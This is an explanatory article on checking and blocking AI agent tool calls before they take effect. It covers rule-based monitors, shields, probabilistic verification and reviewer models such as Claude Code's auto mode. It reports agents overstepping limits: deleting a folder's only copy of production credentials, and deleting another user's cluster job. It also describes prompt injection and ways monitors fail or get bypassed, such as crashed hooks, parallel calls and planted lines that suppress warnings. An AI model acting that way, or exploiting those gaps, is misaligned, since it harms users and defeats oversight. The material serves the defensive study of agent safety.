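# Checking and blocking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

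## What it means to check an action before it takes effect

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions one at a time and receives the result of each before choosing the next. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text, and act through tools, which are functions that look up a record, run a shell command, send a message or change a database. Other agents steer vehicles or robots. Some of these actions can't be undone, such as sending an email. If an agent cancels a flight booking by mistake, the airline may have sold the seat by the time anyone notices.

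Developers put a layer of software between the agent and the world to examine proposed actions and, if necessary, block them. Some of these layers are a few lines of code that compare a command with a list. Others run a second language model over every proposed action, or pass a whole plan to a theorem prover. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the reference monitor, a computer security component described by Anderson in 1972 that stands between a program and everything it might access.

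### The agent loop and the moment of emission

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. The harness executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting a tool call. Anthropic documents the same cycle for agents that run on its Claude models, and notes that a complex task can take dozens of successive calls.

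In this loop, the model only produces text that names a tool and its arguments. That text is a candidate action until the harness runs the call. Emission is the moment when the action leaves the agent's side and can affect something outside. Pruning means discarding a candidate before emission, which wastes only the computing time used to produce it. A trajectory is a sequence of actions with their results, and an agent can propose a whole trajectory or a single action.

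In a simple harness, a tool call's effects are emitted as soon as it runs, but the two steps can be separated. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a side effect as committed once it is durable or visible outside and the system can no longer roll it back automatically. Its software applies file edits to a shadow copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox, so a tool call can run and return a result to the agent before the real workspace changes or any message is sent. Delaying emission gives a check more to examine, because the edits and message text already exist. The delay must end eventually, though, and no check can recall a message once it has been sent.

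### An airline cancellation

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's customer-service agent that a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The agent has four tools, which retrieve the reservation, confirm that the customer has flown none of its flights, compute the hours since booking, and cancel the reservation. Under the policy, the agent may cancel only after verifying that no flight has been flown, and only if the booking is under 24 hours old.

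This example simplifies a longer policy from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. In that policy, a recent booking is only one of several grounds for cancellation; the others include a business-class ticket and a cancellation by the airline. The successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), also requires the agent to list the details and get an explicit yes from the customer before it changes the booking database. The example omits those conditions but keeps a limitation described in the original policy: "The API does not check these for the agent". The API, which is the interface to the booking system, will cancel any reservation on request. If the agent fails to check a condition and no layer between the agent and the API catches the mistake, the cancellation goes through.

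Suppose the customer booked 12 hours ago and has not flown.

| Step | Safe trajectory | Unsafe trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve RES123: record found | Retrieve RES123: record found |
| 2 | Check flown status: no flight flown | Cancel RES123: cancelled |
| 3 | Compute booking age: 12 hours | |
| 4 | Cancel RES123: cancelled | |

Both trajectories leave the database in the same state, and the customer gets what they asked for either way. The shorter one is still unsafe, because the agent would have made the same two calls if the customer had already flown the outbound leg. "Unsafe" here means that the trajectory breaks a rule, whether or not harm follows. He et al. therefore separate utility, which is whether the final state is the intended one, from conformance, which is whether the calls obeyed the rules.

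If the booking were 26 hours old, the correct trajectory would stop after step 3. The agent would complete the task by declining the request and leaving the reservation unchanged.

### Intercept, evaluate, carry out or refuse

Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the basic cycle of a check. Let s be the current state, meaning whatever the policy depends on, and let t be the tool call that the agent proposes. A function Δ(s, t) gives the state that would follow, and a policy function Π labels any state Allow or Block. The monitor suspends the call, computes s′ = Δ(s, t) and evaluates Π(s′). If the result is Allow, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. If it is Block, the tool does not run, the state remains s, and the agent receives feedback it can use to try something else.

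In the airline case, the state is the record of calls so far and their results. After step 1 of the unsafe trajectory, the record holds a single lookup. When the agent proposes the cancellation, the projected record contains a cancellation with no flown-status check before it, so the monitor blocks the call. In He and colleagues' version, the refusal includes the broken rule and the check the agent must run first. Once the record contains satisfactory results for flown status and booking age, the monitor allows the same cancellation.

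The agent receives a refusal like any other tool result and continues its loop. Adding a gate can take little integration work. In the τ² airline environment, every tool call already passes through one function. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) replaces that function with a gate that checks each call that would write to the database and returns a veto as an ordinary error message.

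Deployed systems often have options besides allowing or blocking an action. Anthropic lets developers register hooks, functions that run before a tool call and receive the tool's name and arguments. A hook can allow the call, deny it, send it to a person for approval, or defer it so that the application can resume it later. If several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the rest.

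None of this helps if the agent has another route to the same effect. The design in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) deals with this by keeping the credentials away from the agent. A separate connector holds them, and it must obtain a current permission from the gate before each consequential call. Where the interception sits in the software also matters, because it determines what the check can read. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) distinguishes three positions:

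- Inside the agent framework, a check has the parsed call, the identity of the agent and the framework's own state, but developers need a separate adapter for each framework.
- On the protocol between the model's host and the tool server, it has every call and result as structured messages, whichever framework produced them.
- On the network path to the model provider, it has raw requests and responses and must reconstruct the calls from them.

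An action can get past a check if the check itself breaks or if circumstances change after approval. In Anthropic's toolkit, when a hook crashes before a tool call, the call proceeds to the normal permission rules unless the developer configures crashes to block it. A hook that times out does block the call. Even when a check works, its approval can be out of date by the time the action runs. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) defines an invalid commit as an effect that becomes durable although the current state no longer authorizes it. For example, if bookings can be cancelled only within 24 hours, a booking that was 23 hours and 55 minutes old at the check will be too old if the cancellation runs ten minutes later.

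### Three places to prune

A layer can prune the next action, a set of alternatives for the next action, or a whole plan.

A monitor checks the agent's next action using the history of completed calls with their results and the proposed call with its arguments, but it has no information about what the agent will do afterwards. Many monitors have less information than this. Chen and colleagues point out that any mechanism observes only a projection of the full history, and that it cannot reliably tell a permissible history from a forbidden one if the two look the same in that projection. A monitor that reads only the text of the proposed call receives "cancel RES123" in both trajectories above, so it would have to block both or allow both. This is why some monitors apply rules to the action history.

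A selector chooses among several candidate actions for the same step. It has the same history as a monitor, but it can also compare the candidates with one another. The algorithm in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) samples N candidate actions from the model, uses a selector to pick one based on the context, and executes only that one. This selector looks for the most useful action. To make it a safety layer, a developer adds a filter that discards unsafe candidates first. Suppose the airline agent has retrieved RES123 and produces five samples: three cancel immediately, one checks flown status and one computes the booking age. The filter removes the three cancellations and the selector chooses between the other two, so the agent never has to recover from a refusal. If all five had been cancellations, no candidates would have remained. *Bridging the Agent-World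 Gap* (2026), a survey of models that predict the effects of actions, lists regeneration, in which the system asks the agent for new candidates, as the stronger intervention for that case.

Plan verification checks an agent's whole plan before the first tool call. The plan contains every step and branch the agent intends, but none of the results the tools will return. He et al. give the example of a plan that retrieves a reservation, computes its age, cancels it if it is at most 24 hours old, and otherwise declines. The plan seems sensible, but it doesn't check whether any of the flights have already been flown. A verifier finds that the plan can lead to a cancellation without that check, and rejects the plan before the agent retrieves anything.

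A monitor would have stopped the same plan at its third call, and the delay would have done no harm because the first two calls only read data. But suppose the customer wants to switch flights, and the agent books the replacement before it tries to cancel RES123. A monitor that blocks the cancellation then leaves the customer with two bookings. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that advance checking needs the complete plan, whereas runtime checks can handle a plan that the agent makes up as it goes but cannot verify actions that do not exist yet. A developer can use both.

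### Miss rate, false alarm rate and safe success rate

Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of unsafe actions it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe actions it blocks. The invented counts below are for 1,000 actions that an agent proposes over 100 tasks.

| Candidate actions | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
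| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The check misses 10 of the 100 unsafe candidate actions, a miss rate of 10%, and blocks 45 of the 900 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. Of its 135 blocks, 45 are mistaken, or a third. That share depends heavily on how often the agent misbehaves. If only 10 of 1,000 candidate actions were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, the check would block 9 unsafe actions and about 50 safe ones.

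Neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A check that blocks every action has a miss rate of zero, but it also blocks every safe action. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* therefore reports both the probability that an invalid action commits, which is the miss rate, and the probability that a valid action commits, which is one minus the false alarm rate. If a check estimates the probability that an action is dangerous and blocks it above some threshold, raising the threshold lets more unsafe actions through, and lowering it blocks more safe ones.

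Both rates count actions, while the customer cares about the task. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, set out the arithmetic for tasks. For each task i, let Rᵢ be 1 if the final database matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, and let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent broke at least one rule on the way. Over n tasks:

- success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ
- safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)
- unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate

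The unsafe trajectory for RES123 has R = 1 and V = 1, so it counts toward the success rate but not the safe success rate.

Here is how the same invented 100 tasks might end with and without the check.

| Outcome of 100 tasks | Completed, no violation | Completed with a violation | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 38 | 34 | 28 |
| With the check | 40 | 6 | 54 |

The check blocks 90% of unsafe actions, and unsafe successes fall from 34 to 6. The safe success rate rises from 38% to 40%. Failures rise from 28 to 54, because blocking a wrong action doesn't supply the right one. After the monitor refuses to cancel RES123, the agent may run the missing checks and try again. It may also repeat the refused call until it runs out of turns, or tell the customer that cancellation is impossible. In either of the last two cases, the agent has broken no rule, but the customer still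 has a reservation that policy would have let them cancel.

False alarms and misses both accumulate over long tasks. The table has nine safe candidates per task on average. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 5%, a task with nine safe steps would have a 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% chance of having none, so more than a third of such tasks would include at least one unwarranted refusal from which the agent must recover. With a 10% miss rate, an agent that makes five unsafe proposals gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which doesn't favor the check but is doubtful, since an agent that retries after a refusal tends to propose something similar, and a check that erred on one version may well err on the next.

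The safe success rate can also mislead. When RES123 is 26 hours old, the correct final state is an unchanged database, and a monitor that blocks every call achieves it without breaking a rule. A benchmark with many such tasks will give an overcautious check too high a score, so the rate is easier to interpret alongside the share of tasks in which the right outcome was to do nothing.

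## Monitors that check each action against written rules

Under the airline's policy, the agent may cancel a reservation only after verifying that the customer has flown none of its flights. A person can understand this rule as written, but a program needs a specification that defines which tool call counts as verifying, which result counts as success, and whether a check on one reservation covers another. With those definitions, the program can decide whether a sequence of actions obeys the rule.

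Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed a small language for such rules as part of a system called Agent-C. Its `Before` rule has four parts: the call to guard, a condition that selects when the guard applies, the earlier call that must have happened, and a condition on that earlier call. The airline rule fits this template:

```
Before(
  cancel(reservation = r1), True,
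  c: check_flown(reservation = r2),
  output(c) == "none flown" && r1 == r2
)
```

Here `True` means that the guard applies to every cancellation.

### Evaluating the rule on the history plus the candidate

The monitor checks this rule against its record of completed calls plus the proposed call. Suppose the customer has two reservations, RES123 and RES456, and the agent is careless.

| Step | Candidate action | Decision | Reason | Result |
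|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve RES123 | Allow | Not a cancellation | Record found |
| 2 | Cancel RES123 | Block | No flown-status check so far | |
| 3 | Check flown status of RES456 | Allow | Not a cancellation | None flown |
| 4 | Cancel RES123 | Block | The only check was on RES456 | |
| 5 | Check flown status of RES123 | Allow | Not a cancellation | System error |
| 6 | Cancel RES123 | Block | The check on RES123 failed | |
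| 7 | Check flown status of RES123 | Allow | Not a cancellation | None flown |
| 8 | Cancel RES123 | Allow | Step 7 meets the condition | Cancelled |

The monitor would allow the cancellation at step 4 if the last condition left out `r1 == r2`, and the one at step 6 if it left out the test on the output.

The monitor can keep a set of cleared reservations, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history each time. It would add RES123 after step 7 and look it up at step 8.

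Many rules need no history. Agent-C's language can also express the rule that the delete command never takes a certain directory as its argument, which a program can check from the call alone. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts policies by the information they require. Some depend only on the current call, such as a cap on the size of a transfer. Others relate the call to earlier data, such as a rule that the payee must come from a trusted source. Others add time limits, such as a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old. Rules of this kind don't cover policies about the meaning of free text, such as a ban on insulting emails.

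The list of calls doesn't always contain the information a monitor needs to check a rule. For example, a shop may allow refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid. Agent-C lets the tool's developer supply read-only functions that the monitor can use to query the order database itself.

### What blocking can and cannot enforce

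Blocking works for the airline rule because the rule is a safety specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition, which is that every sequence that breaks the rule has a beginning that no continuation can repair. Cancelling without first making the check is such a beginning, so a monitor that blocks the cancellation call until the check is done keeps the agent's executed actions within the rule.

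A monitor that can only block calls can't enforce a rule that the agent must eventually email a confirmation after each cancellation. Computer scientists call such a rule a liveness property. The agent could always send the email later, so no finite record of its actions shows a violation. The monitor therefore never has a violating call to block, and blocking other calls doesn't send the email.

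Solko-Breslin and colleagues place today's agent monitors in a line of work that goes back to Fred Schneider's 2000 paper on enforceable security policies. Schneider showed that a mechanism that can only watch a program's steps and halt it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker later analysed the edit automaton, a more powerful mechanism that can also suppress actions or insert new ones. It can hold back the steps of a transaction until the transaction is complete, much as Cordon's outbox holds messages. It could also send the missing confirmation if its rules specified the text.

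Agent-C is built around blocking actions, so when an agent breaks a rule that requires it to do something eventually, Agent-C can detect the violation but doesn't fix it. For example, its `After` rule can require the agent to close every file it opens. When the agent tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether its rules allow the session to end there. If a file is still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status and leaves the file open. A developer can often do better by rewriting the requirement as a prohibition, such as barring a second cancellation until the agent has sent the confirmation for the first, although the agent can still stop working without ever sending it.

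Even for safety rules, the guarantee depends on the surrounding software. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a gate keeps all completed actions within a safety rule under four conditions:

- Every effect passes through the gate.
- The system handles decisions and effects one at a time, so the gate always checks against the actual history.
- The gate rejects every candidate that would break the rule, and no action runs before the gate has answered.
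- A rejection, or a failure of the gate itself, really stops the action.

Agents that make several calls in parallel can easily break the second condition. If the policy allows one refund per order and the agent proposes two at once, the monitor may check both at the same time, find no earlier refund, and allow both.

Ferrando also distinguishes attempted actions from completed effects. Suppose a monitor enforces the rule that nobody ever requests an unchecked cancellation. After step 2 in the table, the agent has made such a request, and blocking it doesn't change that. The monitor would treat the rule as permanently broken and refuse the legitimate cancellation at step 8. A gate that checks each candidate action against completed effects avoids this problem. Resetting the monitor after each refusal isn't a safe alternative, because a reset can also erase approvals or withdrawals of approval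 that later decisions depend on.

### Shields: computing the allowed actions in advance

The airline monitor can wait until the last moment to block a cancellation, because refusing to cancel a reservation changes nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which a controller has to slow long before the edge, while every action still looks harmless. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that traditional enforcement intervenes only when the recorded sequence is about to violate the rule, which may be too late for a system like the car.

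One solution is a shield, a component that Bloem and others proposed for enforcing safety rules while a system runs. In 2017 Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The shield needs a safety specification and a simplified, finite model of the environment that covers everything the real environment might do. A program combines these into a game in which, each turn, the environment picks an input and the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The program solves the game by marking the unsafe states, then repeatedly marking every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked one, until it finds no more. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in unmarked states. In the cliff example, the marked states include those where the car is well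 short of the edge but going too fast to stop.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before or after the agent's decision. A shield placed before the decision gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, a technique also called action masking. A shield placed after the decision lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones, so the agent doesn't need access to the list. In either position, the guarantee depends on the model of the environment but not on how well the agent has learned.

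Later work replaced the yes-or-no verdict with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, provide the current version as a Python toolkit called TempestPy. For each state s and action a, it computes a risk:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · p(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of landing in s′, and p(s′) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows an action if its risk is no higher than a threshold the developer chooses.

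In an invented example, a car's shield forbids any action with a collision risk above 0.05. Accelerating has a 0.1 probability of leading to a state where the risk is 0.6, and otherwise leads to one where it is 0.01. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069, so the shield forbids it. Braking has only a 0.02 probability of leading to the dangerous state, so its risk is about 0.022 and the shield allows it. If no action meets the threshold, TempestPy's masking shield offers the least risky ones. A shield that acts after the agent's decision calls a replacement function written by the developer, for example one that always brakes.

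TempestPy removes much of the engineering work of connecting a shield to a learning agent, but the developer must still describe the safety-relevant part of the environment in a formal modelling language and write a function that maps each observation to a state of that model. Pranger and Könighofer automate this for a family of small grid worlds. Large environments are also difficult to shield, because a shield computed in advance must analyse and store every reachable state. Könighofer and colleagues describe a variant that analyses only the next few steps while the agent runs, but nobody can say in advance how long each analysis will take.

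An agent with access to email, a shell and the web has no comparable model of its environment. Some monitors learn to forecast violations instead, but most rule-based monitors for language-model agents make no predictions and check only the call and its history.

### Trigger rules for code, household and driving agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give developers a rule format with three working parts: an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. The airline rule could take this form:

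```
rule @cancel_needs_check
trigger cancel_reservation
check !flown_check_passed
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The monitor here reports the violation to the agent, which can then propose something else. Monitors can also respond by stopping the task, asking the user, or running a prepared action. A change in the environment, such as a pedestrian appearing in front of a vehicle, can also trigger a rule.

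The developer writes the condition `flown_check_passed` as an ordinary Python function, which contains all the logic about history. This makes the format flexible, but it leaves the details that decided steps 4 and 6 out of the readable part of the rule. Kekatos and colleagues object to agent rule systems because each application encodes its multi-step policies afresh in program code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

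Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. For the code agent, they used a benchmark of risky instructions, with 25 categories of 30 instructions each, and wrote rules for each category based on its description. Their results add up to 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which the rules flagged 333. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, because the agent's code didn't contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining 364. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, roughly one in six. The benchmark contains only risky instructions, so the experiment didn't measure the false alarm rate for everyday programming.

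Without rules, the household agent, which controlled a simulated robot, carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced this to zero, but its completion of safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, every run obeyed the traffic laws being tested. Evaluating the rules took milliseconds.

A related kind of gate checks whether an action is possible. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tracks five facts about a household robot: where it has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. The robot can pick up an object only if it has found one and its hand is empty, and it can put something into a fridge only if the fridge is open. After each permitted step, the program updates the facts and checks the next step. The rules take about 250 lines of Python, and checking a plan takes 0.008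 milliseconds.

Bui and colleagues put this gate in front of several planners in a simulator and measured how often the simulator accepted the steps. The acceptance rate rose most, by up to 11 percentage points, for a planner that had no checks or structure of its own. It rose only 2 points for SAGE's own planner, which already runs the same check while planning. The simulator accepts or rejects steps independently of the gate, which makes the result more credible, but the rate can rise simply because the robot no longer attempts steps that were bound to fail. Such a gate also blocks only invalid actions, so it can let harmful ones through. For example, pouring water over a laptop meets every precondition, so stopping it would require a rule like those in AgentSpec.

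### Enforcing order and tracking data in Agent-C

Agent-C's rules can refer to earlier calls. It translates the rule, the recorded calls and the candidate call into a logical formula, then passes that to a solver, a program that determines whether the formula can be true. If it can't, Agent-C rejects the candidate and has the model revise it. Agent-C can access the internal probabilities of an open-weight model, so it intervenes during generation and discards only the offending part of the call. If the model is a commercial one behind an interface, Agent-C has to request a whole new call.

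Kamath and colleagues tested it on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Below, conformance is the score for obeying the rules, and utility is the share of tasks completed correctly while following the policy. Utility corresponds to the safe success rate.

| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without it | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
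| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agent-C refuses every call that breaks its rules, so a conformance score of 100% is expected if the software works correctly. The score doesn't show that the rules capture everything the airline wants. The utility figures are more informative, because a monitor could easily have lowered them. The weaker open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, gained the most. Its utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.5% to 53.3%, compared with 37.4% under AgentSpec rules. Soteria, by He and colleagues, also includes a monitor for rules of this kind, alongside its plan verifier.

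### Replaying recorded runs

Kamath and colleagues wrote rules for particular tools in particular shops, while Kekatos and colleagues tested how much five generic rules could cover. Each generic rule required approval or confirmation before one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating or reconfiguring a device. Kekatos and colleagues used MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, to check recorded runs from public benchmarks against these rules. No agent ran during the study, so the results show when a rule would have fired but not what an agent would have done after a refusal.

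The STAC benchmark contains 483 attacks, each a chain of innocuous calls followed by a harmful last step. The rules flagged the last step in 347 of them (71.8%), and two other monitoring programs flagged the same 347. The other main benchmark, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions planted in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. In its recorded runs of GPT-4o, 1,931 attacks succeeded, and the rules flagged 1,354 of those (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 runs that contained no attack (29.3%). Because there were so few benign runs, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 22% to 38%.

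The rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs in the banking tasks, but only 16.5% and 11.1% in the travel tasks. Kekatos and colleagues attribute this to AgentDojo's logs, which contain no approvals. The condition "approved earlier" is therefore never true, and every transfer breaks the rule, whether an attacker or the customer requested it. A rule that requires an earlier event bans a whole type of action if the log never records that event, so a list of forbidden keywords would have produced the same verdicts.

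To prevent harm, a rule must also fire in time. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which would still be early enough for a monitor that can block it. No rule fired in the remaining 29.9%.

When the logs contained useful context, more specific rules were better at distinguishing harmful actions from benign ones. A data-flow rule can check where a value came from, such as whether the agent got a payee's account number from a trusted source. But an attacker may be able to write to the record that the rule relies on. In tests of a simple version of this check, one planted line suppressed the warning in 94% to 99% of the runs that would otherwise have been flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each value to the specific lookup that produced it, which didn't reduce detection or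 add alarms on benign runs.

### When the facts are uncertain

The rules so far depend on facts that are known for certain, such as whether a flight on a reservation has been flown. Other facts come from classifiers that give only a probability. Suppose a rule forbids sending confidential information to an outside service, and the agent's request draws on two messages. A classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the second 0.25. A monitor that applies a cut-off of 0.5 to each message treats both as non-confidential and allows the call. Yet the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as 0.70, if the messages are never both confidential. It would be about 0.59 if the two were independent, and 0.45 if the second were confidential only when the first was.

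Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the known figures, without assuming independence. Their main example has an agent prepare a file for an outside company:

1. The agent runs a redaction tool on file A, which contains sensitive data with probability 0.9. The tool fails with probability 0.1.
2. It merges the result with file B, which contains sensitive data with probability 0.2.
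3. It copies the merged file and proposes to send it.

The file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive. If all three facts are independent, the first possibility has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total probability is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. In the worst case, the redaction tool fails only on sensitive files, which raises the first possibility to 0.1, and these failures never coincide with B being sensitive, so the total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks at 30% stops the file under the worst-case calculation but lets it through under the independence assumption.

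The gap can be much wider when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on one file. Assuming independence, the chance that both runs fail is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But a tool that misses a name once will probably miss it again, so the true chance may be close to 0.1.

An exact worst-case calculation needs one unknown for each combination of true and false facts, which is more than a trillion for 40 facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, which takes 861 matrix entries for 40 facts. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so it can cause extra false alarms but no extra misses.

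This guarantee covers only the calculation, not the probabilities that go into it. Developers have to estimate a tool's failure rate from tests, and the method assumes that an attacker can't change that rate. That assumption fails if an attacker can word a document so that the classifier overlooks it.

### Errors in the rules themselves

A monitor enforces the rule as written. If the person or model that wrote the airline rule left out `r1 == r2`, the monitor would run normally and approve the wrong cancellation at step 4. Dantas and colleagues regard specification as the field's bottleneck for this reason, and warn that checking against a wrong rule gives false assurance. They cite a benchmark on which language models preserved the meaning of only 24.8% to 34.2% of the descriptions they translated into a formal planning language.

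The figures come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. Models received an English description of a starting situation and a goal, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and had to write both in PDDL, the standard input language for planning programs. The researchers converted each answer and the reference solution into graphs and tested whether they described the same problem. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, after training on the task.

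The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% suggests that checking whether a rule compiles and runs is not enough to show that it is correct. But the result is weak evidence of how often a model will get a safety rule wrong. Both models date from 2024, and their task was to describe planning problems rather than prohibitions. Many of their errors came from declaring types for objects in domains that don't use types, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored those errors.

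More recent models do far better on a narrower task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals written by employees of a game-testing company, and 92% to 96% of the answers were correct. The models had to translate only the goal, since the software can read the starting situation from the game. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the available vocabulary, and the correct answer was to point that out. Each model still produced a formula for two to four of those 45. This is the more worrying mistake for a safety layer, because a policy may require the customer's explicit consent when no tool records consent, and a plausible formula would hide that gap.

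Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules for hazards. For a household robot, 95.6% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. For driving, o1's rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while hand-written rules did so in all eight.

People make such errors too. In the replay study, the letters "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and some read-only calls counted as approvals or financial actions. Kekatos and colleagues noticed these errors when they validated the rules against recorded runs. Correcting the matching raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of benign runs flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%.

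## Monitors that use a second language model

A written rule can protect a named directory, but it can't determine whether "clean up this folder" covers a particular file. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports a test with that kind of request. The folder held two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a production system's credentials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. The automatic check for task success passed because the junk was gone. The paper calls an action overeager if the request didn't authorize it, even implicitly, and it changed something or read from a sensitive location.

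The older safeguard is to ask the user before each risky step, but people tire of answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the approved commands were probably harmless. Still, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, which suggests they read plans more carefully than prompts, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

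A reviewer model is a language model used as a monitor, and it can answer these prompts in place of the user. It reads the candidate action and some of the conversation, then decides whether the action should run. Google announced one for its Chrome browser in December 2025, and Anthropic and OpenAI followed with reviewers for their coding agents in March and April 2026. The three designs differ mainly in which actions they review and what the reviewer can read.

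### Which actions auto mode reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out three tiers:

1. Claude Code runs tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, without review. It does the same for commands that the user has already allowed by rule.
2. It also runs file edits inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
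3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project and the launching of further agents.

Some users' own rules would leave almost nothing for the third tier to check. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with `python` allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. Claude Code suspends such broad rules in auto mode and keeps the narrow ones.

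The first two tiers save time. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a median decision time of 3.3 seconds for a reviewer that read only text. AgentSpec evaluated its rules in milliseconds. The drawback is that a harmful edit inside the project never reaches the reviewer.

The reviewer's instructions combine a fixed template with three lists, written in ordinary prose, that customers can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block, and which exceptions to make. The default block list has more than twenty kinds of action, such as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logging, or sending data to a service the user never mentioned. The template requires the reviewer to judge a command by what it will actually do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to assess the script.

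In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the job could have belonged to someone else.

### What the reviewer gets to read

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose and the tool results.

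The system removes the agent's prose from the reviewer's input because the agent might argue for its action, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and the reviewer could accept the argument. It also removes tool results because they are the main route for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect the agent. For example, a file might tell the agent to post the project's secret keys to a web address, and the agent might try to do so. The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it can still judge the action because nothing in the user's request called for posting keys to an outside address.

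Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the reviewer's input. The reviewer then did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and carries more of the agent's framing. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Because of these omissions, if the agent proposes to delete job abc123 and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing information without relying on the agent's account of it. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks which files have changed and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer also reads the project's file of standing instructions.

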